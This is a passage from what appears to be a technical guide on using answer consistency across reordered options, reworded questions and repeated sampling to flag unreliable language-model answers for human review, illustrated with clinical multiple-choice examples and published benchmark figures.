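An AUROC of 0.67 is clearly better than guessing and within the 0.64 to 0.80 range that Arana and colleagues found for repeated sampling, but about half of Laya's errors are stable under reordering. The Laya results come from one small model that produces no reasoning, so they are a rough guide at best for a large language model.

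The same runs are far more useful for deferral than for voting. A confidence-weighted vote over the orders raised Laya's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% but took about four times the computation. Khan and Logesh L attribute the small gain to errors that mostly persist across orders, which voting cannot correct. Deferring questions whose answers change with the order would cut the error rate among the remaining answers by 9.5 points, though staff would have to handle a quarter of the questions.

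Maya-v1 is the better model, but its flips occur on a smaller share of its errors. Khan and Logesh L also trained a version in which the options share the same position and cannot influence one another. It was 86.0% accurate but flipped on only 0.5% of questions, so almost none of its errors could be detected from flips. A strong general model may give a similarly weak signal. On three of the same question sets, Gemma 4 31B was at least 96.6% accurate and flipped on no more than 2.4% of questions.

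Methods that make answers independent of order also make errors stable, so shuffling cannot reveal them. Runoff, a method by Huang and colleagues, scores each option alone, keeps the best few and compares them in an order that does not depend on the original list. With Runoff, shuffling changed none of Qwen3-8B's answers, but average accuracy was 65.8%, so every error was stable. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse and found that accuracy rose by 2.8 points and the share of stable errors by 6.2 points. Deployers should therefore measure disagreement before any step that combines orders, and check whether their vendor's product already includes one.

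### The swap rule for AI judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge that decides which of two replies is better. Two replies have only two possible orders, so checking both takes one extra run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to accept the verdict if the same reply wins in both orders and otherwise record a tie.

A rule to defer whenever reordering the options changes the answer would apply often. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judge models on 1,200 pairs each, and swapping the candidates reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three other models were inconsistent on 25% to 76% of pairs.

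No single correction would suit every judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever candidate came second in 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and chose the second candidate in 68 of them.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with reference answers. Verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped were right 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the judge, and those that flipped were right 47% to 51% of the time. The second range is near 50% because when a judge picks a different winner in each order, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the reference, so the average over both orders must be 50%. The first range is more informative, but it means that 31% to 40% of the verdicts that passed the check were still wrong.

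Recording a tie can also discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the rule raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points but made no significant difference for three other judges. On a set of adversarial pairs, it lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points because ties replaced correct verdicts. A prompt that asked for reasoning and supplied a scoring guide reduced conflicts between the two orders, and therefore ties. If the system instead sends conflicting pairs to a person, losing those verdicts adds review work rather than errors.

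## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

Unlike reordering the options, rewording can change what a question asks, so the check needs an extra step:

1. Have a language model write several paraphrases of the question.
2. Discard any paraphrase that changes the meaning.
3. Put the original and the remaining paraphrases to the model, with the same options in the same order.
4. Compare the answers.

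Writing the paraphrases is easy, and *SPUQ* got all of them from a single request to ChatGPT. Strict instructions leave fewer paraphrases that change the meaning to catch in step two. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with lay ones, or trimming redundant words. They forbade any change to negation, timing, severity, side of the body, drugs, doses or other numbers. If the model could not apply a rewording safely, it had to return the question unchanged. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) went further, telling its paraphrasing model to avoid negations altogether.

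Some software checks only the form of a paraphrase. For example, the rules in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) require that the paraphrase isn't empty, differs from the original and ends in a question mark. The "must not carry" version of the sotorasib question would pass these checks.

### Testing for the same meaning

Suppose a clinic's software sends an AI model this question: "A 30-year-old woman with a history of anaphylaxis to penicillin has strep throat. Which antibiotic should she take?" Anaphylaxis is a life-threatening allergic reaction. Option A is penicillin V, the usual first choice, and option B is azithromycin, the right answer for this patient.

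One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Software can test for entailment with a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A paraphrase is safe only if it and the original entail each other.

| Reworded question | Original entails it | It entails the original | Right answer |
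|---|---|---|---|
| Which antibiotic should a 30-year-old woman take for strep throat if penicillin has caused her anaphylaxis? | Yes | Yes | Azithromycin |
| A 30-year-old woman has strep throat. Which antibiotic should she take? | Yes | No | Penicillin V |
| A 30-year-old woman with no history of anaphylaxis to penicillin has strep throat. Which antibiotic should she take? | No | No | Penicillin V |

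A one-way test would accept the shortened question because everything in it is true of the patient. A model that accounts for the allergy would answer azithromycin to the original question and penicillin V to the shortened one. Both answers are right, but the software would count a disagreement and send the case to a doctor. A model that ignores the allergy would answer penicillin V both times, and the software would release the wrong answer.

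Alkaeed and colleagues ran the two-way test with three inference models. A paraphrase passed if at least two of the models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or higher in both directions and gave contradiction a low probability. Of 2,000 paraphrases, 1,776 passed. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then reviewed these, as did a clinician who could not see the language models' verdicts. The language models rejected 23. The clinician looked at those again, restored eight and agreed with rejecting the other 15, which left 1,761.

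Even a small share of bad paraphrases matters when a clinic defers on any disagreement. If the 15 discarded paraphrases that passed the entailment test had all changed the right answer and were spread at random, about 6.6% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one. Without the test, the figure could be as high as 64%, because the team discarded 239 of its 2,000 paraphrases. The true figures are probably lower, since a change in meaning doesn't always change the right answer. Some of the 224 paraphrases that failed the test may also have been fine, since nobody reviewed them.

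### Details that a meaning check can miss

Before they used entailment, researchers often compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and accepted a paraphrase if its embedding was close to the original's. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. Entailment suits the task better because it treats contradiction as a separate category, but the classifier that estimates it can still make mistakes on the many small details in clinical questions.

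A rewording meant to be harmless can still change the meaning, including the timing of a treatment. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" becomes "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy." "Immediately" now describes the recommendation instead of the start of treatment, so the insulin no longer reads as urgent. The same study describes software that replaces medical terms with their nearest neighbours by embedding, and lists "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", although auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument usually used to do it.

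Doses and other numbers are easier to protect, because ordinary code can extract every number and unit from both versions and reject the paraphrase if any of them differ. The same check works for drug names and for words such as "not", "denies" and "except".

Replacing medical test names causes a different problem, because the answer options may depend on them. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) describe an exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot in a deep vein. They replaced terms such as "prothrombin time" with everyday words, and two of four models switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The new wording made it unclear which tests in the options matched those in the question. A phrase like "clotting test" could mean the prothrombin time or the partial thromboplastin time,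 and lupus can affect the two differently. Alkaeed and colleagues applied their entailment test only to the question, so it could not detect a mismatch with the options.

An entailment check can also miss changes to long patient histories. If a paraphrase drops one drug from a page of notes, the entailment score may stay above the threshold because nearly everything else still matches. Checking the history sentence by sentence makes a missing detail easier to find.

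### How often clinical answers change

Alkaeed and colleagues put the verified paraphrases to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted for medicine. They used three measures:

- **Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity:** the share of paraphrases that get a different answer from the original question.
- **Confidence variation:** the average change in the probability the model gives its chosen answer.
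- **Worst-case instability:** the share of questions that the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others.

Suppose a model answers B to the original question and to seven of eight paraphrases, and C to the eighth. Its sensitivity on this question is 1/8. The question counts towards the flip rate whichever answer is correct, but it counts towards worst-case instability only if B or C is correct.

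Between 7% and 17% of paraphrases changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. Worst-case instability, which counts a question as unstable if even one paraphrase changes the answer, was higher, at 15% to 37%. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with lay ones were among the most disruptive changes, while abbreviations and the passive voice had less effect. Average confidence variation was only 0.04 to 0.09 and was weakly related to how often a model's answers changed.

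A model can appear stable but have poor accuracy, as with Gemma 2's high agreement shares. In these results for 100 MedQA questions, the last column, calculated from the other two, gives the smallest share of questions that the model could have got wrong in every wording.

| Model | Accuracy on the original wording | Worst-case instability | Wrong in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 29% | 15% | At least 56% |
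| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 18% | At least 33% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 66% | 26% | At least 8% |
| Qwen 3 Biomedical 8B | 72% | 37% | No minimum |

The smallest model looks the most stable because it is wrong so often, and the most accurate one looks the least stable.

Medical training did not reliably help. Across 14 comparisons between a medical model and a general one of the same family and size, only one difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and it favored the general model.

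Compression had a larger effect in some cases. The main results come from models stored at reduced numerical precision to save memory. LLaMA 3.1 8B's worst-case instability on the other question set, DiagnosisQA, was 20.2% at reduced precision but 12.1% at 16-bit precision. A compressed copy of a model therefore needs its own test. These models also answered in a single step without reasoning, so current frontier models may behave quite differently.

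Alkaeed's own study is an example of a poor way to choose a threshold. He tested five older models, including GPT-3.5, on 100 medical exam questions in their original form, with synonyms, and with restructured sentences. He then suggested labels for the models' scores: "very stable" from 0.9 to 1.0, "moderately stable" from 0.7 to 0.9, "mild sensitivity" from 0.5 to 0.7, and "high sensitivity" below 0.5.

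These labels do not measure how likely an answer is to be wrong. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker, but when given a restructured prompt, it chose pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The text similarity scores for the wrong answer were 0.67 and 0.62, so the changed diagnosis would count as "mild sensitivity". A deferral rule should therefore compare the diagnoses themselves.

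### Where harmless rewording ends

Zhao and Yang also tested prompts containing misinformation. They gave four small models 300 questions: medical exam questions, questions about biomedical research, and tweets to sort by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines. Replacing medical terms with lay ones lowered average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Inserting a false health claim lowered it by 7.2 points, despite a note beside the claim that the evidence did not support it. Depending on the task, the false claims changed 5% to 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 15% to 38% of Mistral 7B's.

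For a deferral check, a harmless rewording has to preserve the information in the question as well as its correct answer. Adding a false claim leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it introduces something the original question doesn't entail and gives the model a reason to answer differently. If the answer then changes, the claim may have misled a model that answers the plain question reliably.

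Persuasive arguments fail this test even more clearly. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, the team showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B changed its correct answer in 17.5% of these challenges, GPT-5.1 in 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B in 97.3%.

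Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by an average of 7.1 points. Longer arguments made little difference on average. When models challenged one another, the rate depended much more on which model received the argument than on which had written it.

A clinic that deferred whenever an argument changed the answer would send nearly all of Llama's correct answers to staff. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their results cannot show whether wrong answers change more easily under challenge. If they do, the difference could be useful, but a deployer would have to measure it separately from the effect of rewording.

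### False flips from the answer format

A model can give the same answer in a form that the software misreads. Suppose it answers "B" to the original strep throat question and "A macrolide such as azithromycin would be safest" to a paraphrase. Software that takes the first capital letter from A to D as the answer will record the second reply as option A, penicillin V, and count a flip even though the two replies agree.

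In a similar example, Alkaeed asked a model for an answer in JSON, a structured text format, under the label "answer". When he changed the vocabulary, the model still gave the correct diagnosis but put it under "My answer is", so a program looking for the original label would find nothing.

The extraction rule can greatly affect how many answers are counted as correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same mathematical outputs. A rule that required a specific marker found 1,159 correct answers, and one that took the last number found 1,192. A looser rule found only 720 because it sometimes picked up numbers from the middle of a calculation.

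*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. In its tests of seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid answer matching, which rejected correct answers in unexpected words, and from scoring models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options.

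Alkaeed and colleagues avoided extraction errors by reading the probabilities of the letters A to E directly and taking the most probable one as the answer. But some of the instability they found might disappear if the models could write out their answers.

Replacing missing answers with random guesses may barely affect an average score, but it can make a deferral check unreliable. In *ABCD* (2026), about 98% of outputs from most models followed the requested format, and the software chose a random answer when it could find none. If 2% of replies received a random answer among four options, about 11% of questions with eight variants would show a disagreement even if the model always chose the same option.

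It is better to send unreadable replies to a second model. *Promptception* (2025) looks for a valid letter, then asks GPT-4o mini which option the reply most likely meant. If the second model can't identify an option either, the software can repeat the request or record "no answer". The software should count refusals separately, because a refusal may be a good reason to involve a person but does not mean the model chose a different option.

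Open-ended answers are harder to compare because there are no options to match. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) find in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that standard comparison tools, including entailment models, do not accurately measure whether two answers state the same fact. Their replacement improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 tests.

### Semantic stability

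In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) rate a whole model by how much its answers agree across paraphrases. They write several paraphrases of each prompt and have the model pick its most likely next word at every step, so that sampling adds no randomness. Their score, *semantic stability*, is the share of answers that agree, averaged over all prompts. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compare answers to paraphrases when they compute flip rates for chest X-ray models, but they count any change instead of averaging agreement.

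Flouro and Chadwick develop a compression method that removes part of a model and retrains the rest to imitate a larger one. In one test, removing 32% of the parameters of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, raised its semantic stability from 23.8% to 55.9%. In separate tests with 50 prompts each, stability rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on school mathematics and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. Some of the improvement may come from formatting, since Flouro and Chadwick say the original model's mathematical answers varied in form.

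Compression can also make a model settle on a wrong answer. Across ten wordings of a question asking for the largest planet, the original model gave several answers, including Jupiter, and had an agreement share of 0.20. The compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times, for a share of 0.60.

### Turning paraphrases into an uncertainty score

In 2024, two teams used paraphrases to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. *SPUQ* scores the answer to the original question by comparing it with the answers to the paraphrases:

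confidence = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer to paraphrase *i*, and wᵢ is the similarity between the original question and that paraphrase. In the Jay-Z example, two of four paraphrases received the same answer as the original, so the confidence was 0.50.

The weights are meant to reduce the influence of bad paraphrases, but they can increase it. The similarity measure that worked best counts words that two texts share in the same order. Adding "not" to a question leaves every original word in place, so a paraphrase with the opposite meaning could receive nearly full weight.

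Across five models and four question-answering datasets, *SPUQ* roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy compared with earlier methods. In most cases, paraphrasing worked better than adding stray punctuation or changing the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question. The benefit of adding more variants levelled off at about five.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tried four kinds of rewording, from swapping in synonyms to adding detail to the question. They asked three small models ten versions of each question, then used the most common answer as the prediction and the share of answers that matched it as the confidence.

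They also suggest why this might work. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and *m* measures how strongly the model's internal representation of the question favours A. The model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Each rewording adds some noise to *m*, and the answer stays A as long as the total is above zero. If the noise follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, this happens with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The share of rewordings that receive answer A would then match the model's probability for A, so it could be used to estimate that probability even if the vendor hides it.

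Yang and colleagues compared rewording with the model's token probabilities on nine combinations of model and dataset, and rewording had the higher AUROC in all nine. For Mistral 7B on a set of difficult science questions, rewording reached 0.85 and token probabilities 0.74. But accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.2% with rewording, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning. One question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The answer is saliva in the mouth, but the expanded version of the question mentions "enzyme secretion", which could steer a model towards the option "Enzymes in the stomach".

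Bad rewordings could also have inflated the AUROC, because they create new errors on questions where the answers disagree, and those errors are easy to detect. Yang and colleagues also took the first A, B, C or D in each reply as the answer, so format failures may have contributed. A deployer can avoid the loss of accuracy by releasing the answer to the original wording, as *SPUQ* does, and using the paraphrases only to decide whether to defer.

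More recent tests suggest that rewording a question is useful but not clearly better than repeating it unchanged. Wang and Zhang ran *SPUQ* with the original question and four paraphrases on three question-answering datasets and four models. Its average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy and 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT, both of which resample the original wording. With GPT-5-mini on trivia questions, *SPUQ* scored 0.786 and semantic entropy 0.708, but with the small model Qwen3-4B on questions about a passage, *SPUQ* scored lower, at 0.705 to semantic entropy's 0.736. The best way to divide a fixed number of queries between paraphrases and repeats may therefore depend on the model and the task.

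## Resampling the reasoning and scoring the answers

Reordering and rewording both change what the model reads. Resampling leaves the question exactly as it was and relies on the randomness in how the model writes its reply. In the terms of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies uncertainty methods by what they vary, it varies the output while the input and the model's parameters stay fixed. Nobody has to check a paraphrase, and the method works on open-ended questions, which have no options to shuffle. It has four steps:

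1. Send the same question several times, in separate sessions, with the temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning that led to it.
3. Convert equivalent answers to one form, so that 26 and 26.00 count as the same.
4. Compare the answers.

The sessions need to be separate because a model that can see its earlier reply may repeat it. The software ignores the reasoning because two runs that answer KRAS G12C agree even if one recalled the drug's trials and the other ruled out the alternatives.

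### What temperature does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. The temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the leading candidate, and at T = 0 the model always picks it. For example, if a model answers with a single letter and gives B a probability of 90% and C 10% at T = 1, it picks B more than 90% of the time at lower temperatures.

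| Temperature | Probability of B | Probability of C | Chance that five samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 94% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 59% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 24% |

The model and the question are the same in every row, so a deferral threshold chosen at one temperature does not carry over to another. Temperature affects the answer less directly when the model reasons first, because a different word early on may change the rest of the reasoning or make no difference.

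Very low and very high temperatures both tend to weaken the signal. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight open models on function calls, the structured commands that a model sends to other software, for example to transfer money. With ten samples per request, AUROC was 0.05 lower at the lowest temperature they tried than at 1.0. It was 0.04 higher at the next setting above 1.0, but still higher settings lost that gain. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, ran four tests on short-answer questions and found that the best temperature for their simplest score was between 0.7 and 1.2 each time.

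The results in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) don't clearly fit its statement that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise. The accuracy gap between the reasoning its method rated reliable and the rest was 23 points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0.

A high temperature can also make the answers worse. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that raising GPT-3.5's temperature improved the AUROC but lowered accuracy. Ye and colleagues avoid this trade-off by taking the answer from a separate run at temperature zero and using the samples at 1.0 only to judge it.

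### Models with few sampling controls

Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the related settings top-p and top-k. Users can still set its reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) indicate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lets users change the temperature, so the controls can differ between models from the same company.

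A deployer can still resample a model like Opus 4.7, but only with the randomness the vendor has built in. Software written for an older model may still send a temperature setting that no longer has any effect. The first thing to measure is therefore how often identical requests get different answers. That rate varied widely among the GPT models that Ok and colleagues tested. If repeats almost never disagree, the deployer has to create variants by reordering or rewording the input.

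Long reasoning may also weaken the signal. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same total number of tokens, agreement between samples was a much worse guide to errors at high effort. They suggest that the model may already generate and discard several candidate answers within one long run, which hides some of the disagreement that would have appeared between short runs.

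### Four ways to score the answers

In these formulas, p is the fraction of samples that gave a particular answer:

- **Agreement share:** the largest p. The warning score is one minus this number.
- **Any flip:** 1 if at least two answers differ and 0 if they all match.
- **Entropy:** −Σ p ln p, summed over the different answers.
- **Semantic entropy:** the same sum, calculated after putting answers with the same meaning into one group.

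For a 4-1 split, entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), which is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. Five samples can split in only seven ways:

| Split | 1 − agreement share | Any flip | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3-2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 2-1-1-1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.61 |

These figures use natural logarithms. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses base 2, so its maximum entropy for five samples is 2.32 instead of 1.61. Anyone who copies an entropy threshold from a paper should check which base the paper used.

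With five samples, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the agreement share, except that it also breaks ties. With more samples, the two can rank cases differently. For eight answers, a 4-4 split has a lower agreement share than a 5-1-1-1 split (0.50 against 0.63) but also a lower entropy (0.69 against 1.07). The choice seems to matter little. Ye and colleagues compared the two scores on ten sets of function-calling tasks, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

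How the software groups the answers can matter more. Suppose a clinic asks the earlier question about strep throat without giving options, and the five replies are "azithromycin" twice, "Zithromax", "Z-Pak" and "penicillin V". Grouping them by exact wording gives a 2-1-1-1 split with an entropy of 1.33. But Zithromax and Z-Pak are brand names for azithromycin, so grouping by meaning gives a 4-1 split with a semantic entropy of 0.50.

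Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each entails the other. Ye and colleagues found that this worked badly for function calls, where the same command can list its arguments in different orders. Grouping commands by their structure gave an AUROC of 0.74 on their full set of tasks, compared with 0.72 for exact matching.

None of the four scores depends on which answer the software will release. If that answer comes from a separate run, it may be penicillin V while all five samples are azithromycin. The entropy would be zero even though every sample contradicts the released answer. In that case, the software should count how many samples match the released answer. Fadeeva and colleagues found that a score of this kind beat semantic entropy for five of six models, though the difference was negligible for one of the five.

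### How many samples

A small set of samples can easily miss a less common answer. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that five samples all give the first answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| How often the rival appears | Five samples all agree | Ten all agree | Twenty all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

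To have a 95% chance of seeing the 10% rival at least once, the clinic would need 29 samples.

Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question nine times out of ten. Missing the less common answer does no harm if the common one is right. If the common answer is wrong, a check that draws five samples and defers on any disagreement releases it 59% of the time. Drawing 20 samples cuts this to 12%, but the same rule would then defer 88% of the time when the common answer is right. With many samples, it makes more sense to set a threshold on the share that agree. Requiring 16 matching answers out of 20 would release about 96% of these correct answers, but also the same share of equally consistent wrong ones, because agreement doesn't distinguish between them.

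Entropy also tends to come out too low when it is estimated from few samples. In the 90-10 example, the true entropy is 0.33, but the average estimate from five samples is 0.22. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows the same underestimate for semantic entropy at commonly used sample sizes. *SENECA* (2026) offers a better estimator for small samples but notes that no formula can remove the bias in every case. A deployer who takes the same number of samples for every case and sets the threshold on labelled cases can mostly ignore this bias. But if some cases get five samples and others get 20, their entropies are not comparable.

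Del and colleagues measured how much extra samples help. They drew ten answers per question from three open reasoning models, then repeatedly picked random subsets of two, five or eight answers to see how well agreement within a subset separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Questions | AUROC, two samples | Five samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three sets) | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
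| Engineering | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| Health | 0.634 | 0.695 | 0.718 |
| Law | 0.614 | 0.655 | 0.668 |

Most of the gain from extra sampling came by the fifth sample, but the differences between subjects were larger than that gain. Eight samples on a health question were less informative than two on an engineering question. On function calls, Ye and colleagues gained 0.03 by going from five samples to ten, and another 0.03 by going from ten to 40.

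### What "When Models Hesitate" found

Arana and colleagues used the entropy of five samples at a temperature of 0.7 on their 130 prompts. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across models and was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.96 on formatting tasks such as listing three colours in JSON.

The multiple-choice figure is the most useful one for a clinic, and 59 of the 101 errors came from those questions. The formatting result is much less impressive than it looks, because the software checked each reply against the formatting rule and recorded "satisfied" or "not satisfied" as the answer. Anyone with such a rule can use the same check to reject the failures directly.

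Arana and colleagues also report that coverage and accuracy stayed the same for every entropy threshold up to 0.5, and they conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning. The results stayed the same because no split of five samples has an entropy between 0 and 0.50, so every threshold in that range means deferring on any disagreement. A threshold of 0.6 also accepts 4-1 splits, which raises coverage from 81% to 94%, but slightly more than half of the additional answers are wrong.

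The comparison with semantic entropy shows little about whether grouping answers by meaning helps. The two scores had identical AUROCs for two of the four models and similar ones for the others, so the team concludes that grouping by meaning adds no measurable benefit for structured tasks. But their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after tidying numbers and letters, and they acknowledge that it is functionally equivalent to their own score for such tasks. Free-text answers would be needed to test whether grouping by meaning adds anything.

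They also tried an alternative to deferral. When the samples disagree, the software asks the model again and instructs it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, leaving 40 errors among the 520 answers, equal to the number of stable errors. Asking again in every case gave 100% accuracy and used 29% more tokens. That perfect score is hard to believe, since GPT-4o-mini had answered only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The team notes that step-by-step reasoning may account for part of the improvement regardless of which cases the software selects.

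### Repeats or new wordings

A deployer who can run a model six times per question could repeat one wording six times or use six wordings once each. Cox and colleagues compared these options with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They scored the answers with their own measure, which turns each answer into an embedding and adds up the variance across all dimensions, so answers with nearly the same meaning count as a small disagreement instead of a full one.

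| Total runs | Wordings × answers to each | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Answering six wordings once each did slightly better than answering one wording 12 times, and it took half as many model runs. Most of the gain on TriviaQA came from adding one more wording.

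The gain was smaller with the more common scores. Using six wordings instead of one raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA and from 0.602 to 0.620 on Natural Questions. Plain entropy's AUROC rose from 0.743 to 0.782 on TriviaQA but did not improve on Natural Questions, where it was barely better than guessing.

The gain from rewording the question also depended on how the developer had trained the model. Spreading 12 runs over six wordings raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Cox and colleagues think that assistant training makes a model's answers depend more on the exact wording of the question. If they are right, the chat result is the better guide for deployers, who nearly always use models trained as assistants.

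These models are old, and no published test seems to divide a fixed budget this way on models released in 2026. The nearest newer results, from Wang and Zhang on rewording and from Ok and colleagues on reordering, are mixed. Using several wordings is a sensible default, but a deployer should check that it beats repeating the same wording on the model they use.

### Cheaper ways to get the signal

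**Beam search.** Repeated sampling often produces duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples per trivia question from the small model Gemma 3 4B, and 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when the answer was two to four tokens long. Beam search keeps the most likely partial answers at each token, drops the rest, and returns a list of different answers with their probabilities. In one example, a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria answered Canberra in all five samples. Beam search gave Canberra a probability of 90% and also listed Melbourne, the correct answer.

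The list leaves out every answer that did not make it into the beam, while sampling suffers from chance. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has the smaller expected error whenever the listed answers cover more than this share of the total probability:

1 − 1/(2√M)

With M sampled answers, the sampling error for a score between 0 and 1 is at most about 1/(2√M), while the error from an incomplete list is at most the total probability of the answers it leaves out. With ten sampled answers, the list must cover at least 84% of the probability for its error bound to be no larger than the sampling bound. It did so for 23% of the trivia questions. This condition is stricter than necessary, and in tests with six models, beam search improved the simplest score every time, though the gain was negligible for one model. Performance levelled off at about five candidates for open-ended questions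 and two for multiple choice.

However, beam search is poorly suited to most current deployments. It needs token probabilities, which many vendors withhold, and its advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test it on long reasoning.

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure instability within a single chain of reasoning. At each token, the method adds the entropy of the model's candidates to a measure of how much the probabilities have shifted since the previous token. The highest sum in the run is the warning score. In tests of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 300 school mathematics problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74.

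In 100 runs, the model was right 46% of the time when instability peaked in the first quarter of the reasoning and 14% of the time when it peaked in the second half, though only 14 runs peaked that late. Early instability may mean that the model has corrected itself.

This method needs one query instead of five or more, but the evidence for it is limited. Without the entropy term, the AUROC fell to about 0.52, so the measure of shifting probabilities is nearly useless by itself. A limit of 128 tokens may have cut off some solutions, which would count as errors. On ReClor, a set of logic questions, higher instability instead went with correct answers, because most of the errors were stable. Like beam search, the method needs token probabilities.

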